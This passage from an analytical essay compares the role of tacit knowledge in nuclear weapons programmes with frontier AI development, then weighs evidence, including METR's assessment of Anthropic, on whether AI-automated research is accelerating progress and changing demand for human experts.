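| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Staff with experience of an earlier bomb | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
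|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | Apparently not |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | Apparently not |

MacKenzie's dates can't show how long the design work took, because each country was building factories for fissile material at the same time. The United States was also richer than the others and was fighting a war.

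Britain is the most useful case because more than 20 of its scientists had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos. Congress ended the collaboration in 1946, and the scientists left their written records behind. They then wrote from memory what they hoped would be a working manual. Klaus Fuchs, who had collected the same information for the Soviet Union, remembered the most and had also kept some papers.

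The British team hoped that the manual would spare it most of the work done at Los Alamos. Its members could list the parts of the bomb and explain how it worked, but none had seen every stage of production, and they could know what a finished part should be like without knowing how to make it. In 1944, planners expected that a research establishment for both reactors and weapons would need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons. The team also changed the design twice, first because it thought the American way of preparing the bomb for flight was unsafe. It was still solving serious problems shortly before the test.

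Britain therefore had both people and a description, but took a year longer than the Soviet Union did with documents alone. This was partly because Stalin gave his programme priority over everything else, while British ministries were reluctant to release skilled staff. The British also lacked some explicit knowledge, and had to repeat experiments because the detailed results were in America. Still, 20 people from a laboratory of 3,000 could evidently bring home only a small part of what the organization knew.

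The United States ran into similar trouble when it opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its staff could read Los Alamos's secret documents, but few had designed a bomb. Their first two tests failed, and one left the tower that held the device standing. Livermore had no success until 1955. However, it had chosen unfamiliar designs, so inexperience may not have been the main cause. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, which is evidence against the strongest claims about the importance of tacit knowledge.

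Later programmes could buy equipment that the first ones had to invent. Iraq bought a lot of it and collected the published research, but still had no bomb when war interrupted its programme in 1991, after about 15 years. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this mainly to a lack of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also forced Iraq onto a harder route to fissile material. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and still needed several years to make it work.

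Countries usually filled such gaps by training their own people. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost never relied on foreign recruits for important work. They sent their own scientists to laboratories abroad, often for civilian nuclear research, and brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, trained at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. After 1991, Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would move to countries such as Libya and North Korea, but there was no mass exodus to such countries. Carrigan thinks those governments paid too little attention to students who left such countries to study abroad.

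### Three physicists and a library

A secret American experiment seems at first to contradict this. In May 1964 the Livermore laboratory began testing whether a country without nuclear secrets could design a bomb. It hired David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, three physicists with recent doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The experiment's name refers to the unknown number of countries that might one day have the bomb.

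Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes three physicists who began in a university library and used only unclassified sources. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and an intermediary passed the description to experienced bomb designers whose names they did not know. The designers calculated what would have happened and sent back the result. After three years of part-time work, the physicists submitted a design. A Livermore weapons designer eventually told them that it would have produced an explosion about the size of the one at Hiroshima. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the official conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

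Nautilus concludes that a lack of fissile material, not of scientific know-how, stopped countries from building a bomb. The experiment supports this only for the know-how that goes into a design on paper. The three physicists did not have to produce fissile material, train machinists or find out why a part had failed, tasks that gave the British and Soviet teams much of their trouble. Each time the physicists proposed a test, experts also gave them a reliable answer, which a new nuclear state would not have. They therefore never had to wonder whether a bad result came from their idea or from clumsy laboratory work.

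The experiment therefore fits the history of the British programme better than it first appears to. By the 1960s a few capable people could work out a bomb design from public sources, but an organization still had to learn how to make the bomb.

### Fogbank

The United States later lost the ability to make a classified material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. A plant at Oak Ridge made Fogbank until 1989. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed a new supply. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of how to make Fogbank and that almost everyone who had made it had retired or left. The problem cost an extra $69 million and delayed the work by at least a year.

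Los Alamos later explained the failure in its own journal. Engineers had reconstructed the old process, but the new material was not quite the same. They eventually found that the original had depended on an impurity that modern methods removed from one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so bringing all of them back would not have solved the problem. Their unknowing reliance on it resembles the unnoticed habits that Collins found in laboratory work.

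Fogbank shows that a rich and experienced country can lose a skill within 20 years and later recover it. American engineers got production working again, with samples of the old material to compare with the new and a government willing to keep paying.

MacKenzie and Spinardi expected more accidental losses of this kind if countries stopped nuclear tests. During a pause in testing that began in 1958, designers came to trust their computer programs more, especially as senior colleagues left. A later test showed that the designers had seriously underestimated how much ageing affected some weapons. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992. Gusterson (2005) describes laboratories using simulations to train new scientists to look after weapons they can't test.

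### Does missing know-how stop a programme or slow it?

Dennis reviewed much of the same history and concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge is more likely to slow a programme than to stop it. He expects such a programme to fail more often in its early years, cost more and take longer. His article appeared in a CIA journal, but he wrote it as an outsider without access to secret material. Like Collins, he points out that equipment can replace a skill. A common method of copying DNA once worked only in laboratories where a technician had "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

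MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly concede that people trying to reinvent the bomb would know it was possible and could learn relevant skills in the nuclear power industry. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they said that nothing in their research ruled out someone putting together a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts. They conclude only that lost skills would slow a country that tried to rearm and give other countries a better chance of noticing.

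Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, revised the argument by locating tacit knowledge in the dealings between people and organizations across the whole weapons industry, not only in designers' heads. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly argues that a weapons industry deteriorates and becomes harder to rebuild unless governments keep funding it, training recruits and modernizing its sites. Ritchie still thinks a government willing to accept any cost and delay could probably rebuild it. On this account, keeping the 50 best designers would not be enough if the factories they worked with had closed.

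In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans instead blames slow programmes on poor management. He counts seven countries that started dedicated bomb projects before 1970, all of which succeeded. Of ten that started later, only three had succeeded when he wrote. Successful projects took about seven years on average in the earlier group and about 17 in the later one, even though far more information was available by then. He argues that leaders in countries with weak institutions tend to interfere, demand quick results and set scientists against each other, so good people stop telling the truth or leave. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein jailed two leading nuclear scientists, one of whom later ran the bomb programme.

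Hymans's explanation accounts for why programmes slowed down as knowledge spread, which tacit knowledge alone does not. But the slowdown may have other causes, since export controls became stricter after 1970 and the later countries were mostly poorer. The Soviet programme is also hard for Hymans to explain, because its scientists worked under Beria and still finished in four years. Perhaps Beria frightened them but left most scientific decisions to Kurchatov and Khariton. Management and tacit knowledge are hard to separate, since people pick up a skill only if they stay long enough and can admit mistakes. Lambert complains that directors at large AI laboratories push their own group's work into a model, which would be a milder form of the management problem Hymans describes.

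### Comparing the bomb with AI

Each main input to a bomb programme has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Bomb programme | Frontier AI | What they have in common | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Chips | Expensive and slow to obtain | A bomb uses up its material, while chips can train many models |
| Weapon design | Algorithms | Outsiders can learn a lot from documents | An old bomb design still works, while an old algorithm may not be competitive |
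| Running the plants | Running training and data pipelines | A detail nobody noticed can spoil the result | Engineers can copy software exactly and run it again |
| Staff in secret towns | Staff who change employers | A small group has much of the judgement | AI researchers can legally take theirs to a competitor |

A country with half the fissile material for a bomb can't build one, but a company with half the chips it wanted can still train a somewhat weaker model. Moonshot came close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute, and no bomb programme could have made up for a shortage of that size by clever design. Companies can also rent chips from each other, as Anthropic does from xAI, so even a competitor's chips may be available.

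It may be easier to keep chips from a rival than it was to keep uranium from the Soviet Union. Groves bought up nearly all the known ore, but the Soviet Union found more once it started looking. Advanced chips have to be manufactured, and they come from a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, whose engineers have a great deal of tacit knowledge. A shortage of chips is therefore partly a shortage of experienced people in the chip industry.

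Algorithms, like bomb designs, are hard to keep secret. Dobson said his team's big advantage over the wartime scientists was knowing that a bomb could work, and DeepSeek similarly knew that a reasoning model could work when it followed OpenAI's first one. But a training recipe in the form of code, such as Ai2's, can supply most of what is needed to produce a model, whereas a bomb design on paper still leaves much of the work to be done.

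When production went wrong, the Fogbank engineers needed years to find out why their material differed from the old one, while SmolLM3's developers solved a similar problem within a day. AI companies can still lose know-how if they delete old data and code, or if nobody remembers why the code does what it does.

Judgement is probably scarce in both bomb design and AI because only a few people have seen many full tests or full-size training runs. Bomb designers could carry out few such tests, and AI companies can afford few such runs. Yet the people who built the first successful AI chatbots can't have needed ten years of experience with the technology, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only five years after Google researchers invented the Transformer.

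AI researchers move much more freely than the bomb designers did. An AI company can hire someone who was working on a rival's model last month. The US Army kept its bomb designers in a guarded town and censored their letters, and other countries that wanted the bomb had to send students abroad for years.

### A moving goal and a product that copies

A bomb programme had a fixed goal. The Soviet bomb of 1949 was a copy of one from 1945, and it still made the Soviet Union a nuclear power. An AI company that took four years to match a current model would have no frontier model to sell. A newcomer spends a year or two relearning unwritten skills. Britain could tolerate that delay in 1952, but it could leave an AI company unable to compete.

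A finished model is also far more useful to a thief than a bomb design was. After its spies obtained drawings, the Soviet Union still had to build an industry to make the bomb, while someone who steals a model's weights needs only the chips to run it. The thief can easily make more copies of the weights, whereas a second bomb needs as much fissile material as the first.

Models can also pass on some of the knowledge that went into them, through distillation or by explaining training code to a beginner. Some models can now do parts of AI research. Having a bomb helped a country much less in designing a better one.

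For these reasons, the uninvention argument applies less well to AI. If every company stopped training new models for two generations, the skill of managing very large training runs might well disappear. But model weights don't decay as warhead parts do, so people could keep using existing models, including to help recover the lost skills.

### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. It proposed giving AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term government contracts, and giving their equipment orders the same priority as those for the most urgent military projects. A few months earlier, Aschenbrenner had predicted that the government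 would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, partly because private companies were so bad at protecting secrets.

Congress did not create such a programme in the year that followed. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he described as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He ordered the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers could use AI to make discoveries faster. This aim was much narrower than the commission's, and private companies continued to build the frontier models.

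A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would no longer need government money. OpenAI has committed to spend more on compute in 2026 alone than the Manhattan Project cost, adjusted for inflation.

The government could instead make companies pool their chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI division and xAI were together using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. If OpenAI's compute grows threefold a year, as its spending on compute has, it would reach that level in about 14 months. A pooled project would gain roughly that much time, and only if it took every chip away from paying customers.

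A project could also combine the know-how of companies that now keep secrets from each other, which might be worth more than the chips. But a secret project would probably have to turn away many of the people it needed, because many AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China and might struggle to get a security clearance. The Manhattan Project accepted the security risk of relying heavily on scientists born abroad, including refugees from Germany. One of those refugees, Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets about the bomb to the Soviet Union.

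Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a government could not hide a project of this size, and that China would be more likely to sabotage it than to wait for the United States to gain permanent superiority. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that the commission had given little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. The Manhattan Project also began partly from a mistaken belief about a rival, since Germany had decided against a similar effort by the time the American one was under way.

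It would also be hard to know when an AI project had succeeded. The bomb project reached its goal with the test in July 1945, and everyone who watched could see that the bomb worked. Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI, and a government that announced it had built it would have to keep buying chips and hiring people to stay ahead.

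## Does AI that does research make human experts less scarce?

AI systems now write code, run experiments and suggest ideas at the companies that build them. If they can do the work of experienced researchers, a shortage of those researchers should matter less. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI themselves. It shows AI taking over a lot of research work, but not yet replacing the people who decide what to try.

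### What the companies reported

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its model research Claude "leads" under human supervision. By the company's count, the share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains that Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

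The index also weights tasks by staff time rather than importance. If choosing the data for the next model takes 1 per cent of staff time, it counts for 1 per cent of the index, even though a bad choice could spoil the model.

That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

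Workers' estimates of how much AI helps them are rising but hard to trust. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered earlier findings that people overrate the help they get from AI.

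In an independent test in July, Kirgis and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) gave AI agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. The agents' weakness presumably lay in choosing experiments or drawing conclusions. However, the test covered only two papers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both built stronger models since.

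### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines one company much more closely. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

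The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the finding may apply only to tasks that software can grade, and not to "messy" ones.

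Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. If people were 12 times as productive and progress only doubled, something other than their output must have limited progress. They may also have overestimated the benefit.

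Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his own opinion, considers what this would mean if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If engineers used to spend half their time on that other work, they could at most double what they get done, even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that much of the extra code added little, or that engineers were using code to replace some of their thinking. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

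On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on the models it expects to build. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models Anthropic had in July may already have met it.

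### When would progress keep accelerating by itself?

A single doubling in pace could be a one-off gain. Cunningham and colleagues ask when better AI would speed up research enough for progress to keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition has three parts:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

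The return to research accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. This means that after efficiency doubles, a company needs twice as much research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

The last part comes from data on compute and test scores. A model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when efficiency rises by one unit on a natural logarithmic scale, or about 4.5 points when efficiency doubles. To meet the condition, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort. The condition becomes 1 × g × 6.5 > 1, where g is the gain in research effort per point, so g must be above about 15 per cent.

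To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of the period and a fourfold gain by the end, a figure Anthropic's staff had reported for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. That works out to about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. They think fourfold is very likely too high, so the true gain was probably even lower.

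To meet the threshold, research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points. Anthropic's employees reported about that gain to METR in the autumn, but they were using a later model that presumably scores well above Opus 4.8, so the required gain would be larger. Research effort also depends on chips, not just on employees' productivity. Still, if employees became twice as productive between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, and the two are less than 4.5 points apart, the most recent gain per point could be above the threshold.

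The threshold itself is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list a recent estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Using ten instead of three would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so even the 9 per cent estimate would exceed it.

### Why the remaining human tasks can become more valuable

Tadepalli divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so a surplus of code is of limited use if nobody has time to decide what to build. As AI takes over more tasks, people concentrate on the ones that remain. His formula for research output is:

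R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, L is the number of researchers, X is the amount of AI labour measured in researcher equivalents, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The formula holds until α reaches X/(L + X). After that, the AI labour is spread so thinly that researchers do better by returning to some of the automated tasks.

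The table applies the formula to a company with AI labour equivalent to ten researchers for every person it employs. It gives both results as multiples of their values without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Research output | Output added by one more researcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

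When AI can do three-quarters of the tasks, an additional researcher is worth nearly four times as much, because that person relieves a shortage that slows all the other work. Once AI can do more than about 91 per cent, human labour loses this extra value. With more AI labour, the extra value would peak higher and later. Tadepalli writes about the pace and cost of research rather than pay, but companies would presumably offer researchers more while AI can do many of the tasks but not nearly all of them.

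That stage might be short. Tadepalli estimates that AI takes over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work each time the length of task it can complete doubles. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If both rates hold, AI would go from doing a quarter of the tasks to nine-tenths in about ten months.

But the estimate assumes that the tasks people finish fastest are the easiest to automate. An experienced researcher may see within an hour that an experiment isn't worth running, and AI may still get that decision wrong after it has learned to write code that would take a person a month. The model also treats all researchers as interchangeable. A programmer whose work AI takes over can't necessarily do the tasks that remain, so the gain in value could go to a small group.

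### If human judgement is the limit

In this case, companies would have plenty of code and experiments but too few people who could choose between them. Kirgis and colleagues' test supports this, as does METR's finding that people still control Anthropic's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

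AI may be improving at judgement too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic chose the decisions and ran the comparison, so an outside test with researchers from several companies would be more convincing.

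Judgement would seem to be the main limit on research if companies kept paying more for experienced researchers while coding got cheaper, and if teams with better leaders got far more out of the same AI systems. This would seem much less likely if agents began to choose research directions that independent experts accepted.

AI may also make experts scarcer later by changing how people learn. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people in 2025. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that staff often took questions to Claude instead of to colleagues, which left fewer chances for mentoring. Many worried about losing their coding skills. If beginners no longer do routine work or talk to more experienced colleagues, they may never acquire an expert's tacit knowledge.

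### If chips are the limit

AI researchers use chips that could otherwise run experiments. The toy laboratory from earlier had enough chips for 900 experiments a year but only enough staff for 600. Suppose AI agents double the staff's capacity to 1,200 experiments but use a fifth of the chips. The remaining chips can run only 720 experiments, so the laboratory gains 120 experiments a year and is now limited by chips instead of staff.

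Companies are already making this trade. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, and the statement doesn't give the final share. But OpenAI clearly thought running them was worth chips it could have used for something else.

The outcome depends partly on how quickly AI becomes more efficient in its use of chips. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI labour about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling his model needs for self-sustaining acceleration. When he varied the uncertain numbers, this condition held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations, and efficiency was a tighter limit than the tasks still done by humans in 80 per cent. His model leaves out the chips needed for experiments,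 so it probably understates how much a chip shortage would matter.

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic. It was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. That doesn't rule out a large increase in compute for experiments or for running agents, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

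A useful test would be to give a company's researchers better agents but no more chips. If progress soon levels off while experiments wait in a queue, chips are the limit. METR estimates that AI has already given Anthropic most of a doubling. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, a doubling was the most that extra labour could achieve, so another large gain without more chips would count against an elasticity that low.

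### If know-how moves into models and records

Human researchers often abandon an experiment without writing down why. When AI agents run experiments, a company can log all their commands, results and mistakes. It could then search these logs or train its next model on them. Because the logs would record some of the company's tacit knowledge, it would lose less when a researcher left, and a new recruit could learn from thousands of failed experiments.

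Know-how recorded in files could spread faster, because files are easier to copy than experience. Someone who stole the research logs along with a model's weights would also learn much of what was tried in developing the model. A company that released a model trained on its own research records might also give customers some of what its researchers had learned.

For now, the evidence points more towards concentration. The models behind Anthropic's speed-up include three that finished training between July and October 2026, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had not released any of them by the time of METR's report, so competitors couldn't use them or distil them. A researcher who leaves Anthropic can remember what worked, but loses access to the model that helped find it.

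Anthropic also redacted from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this information "could accelerate other AI developers", and McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk handing others "a roadmap". The company has commercial reasons to say this, but the redactions suggest that it thinks at least some of its methods for using AI in research have not spread.

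If know-how is concentrating, companies with the strongest internal models should pull further ahead of rivals with similar numbers of chips and experienced staff. If it is spreading, those rivals should show a similar speed-up within months. METR has published an assessment of this kind only for Anthropic, so outsiders cannot yet make the comparison.

### Has hiring changed?

Anthropic is still hiring. It had around 3,000 employees in late 2025, which implies that it added roughly 190 people a month over the previous year and 230 a month from then until September 2026. Its annual growth slowed from more than threefold to about twofold, but growth rates commonly fall as companies get larger, and the 3,000 figure is rounded.

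Tadepalli cites estimates that staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI and about 2.4-fold a year at AI laboratories in general since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Most of that period predates capable research agents, so these figures can't show how companies are responding to those agents. According to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, Joel Becker of METR said in early 2026 that he expected professionals inside the laboratories to keep working for at least another year, though on different tasks.

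Total headcount can hide a large change in who gets hired. A company could keep growing while cutting back on junior programmers and competing harder for a few senior researchers. Cunningham and colleagues have asked companies to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted separately. Fewer junior hires and rising pay for senior researchers would suggest that AI was replacing routine skill while judgement stayed scarce. If companies stopped competing for senior researchers too, while their models kept improving, that would be much stronger evidence that AI had made experts less scarce.
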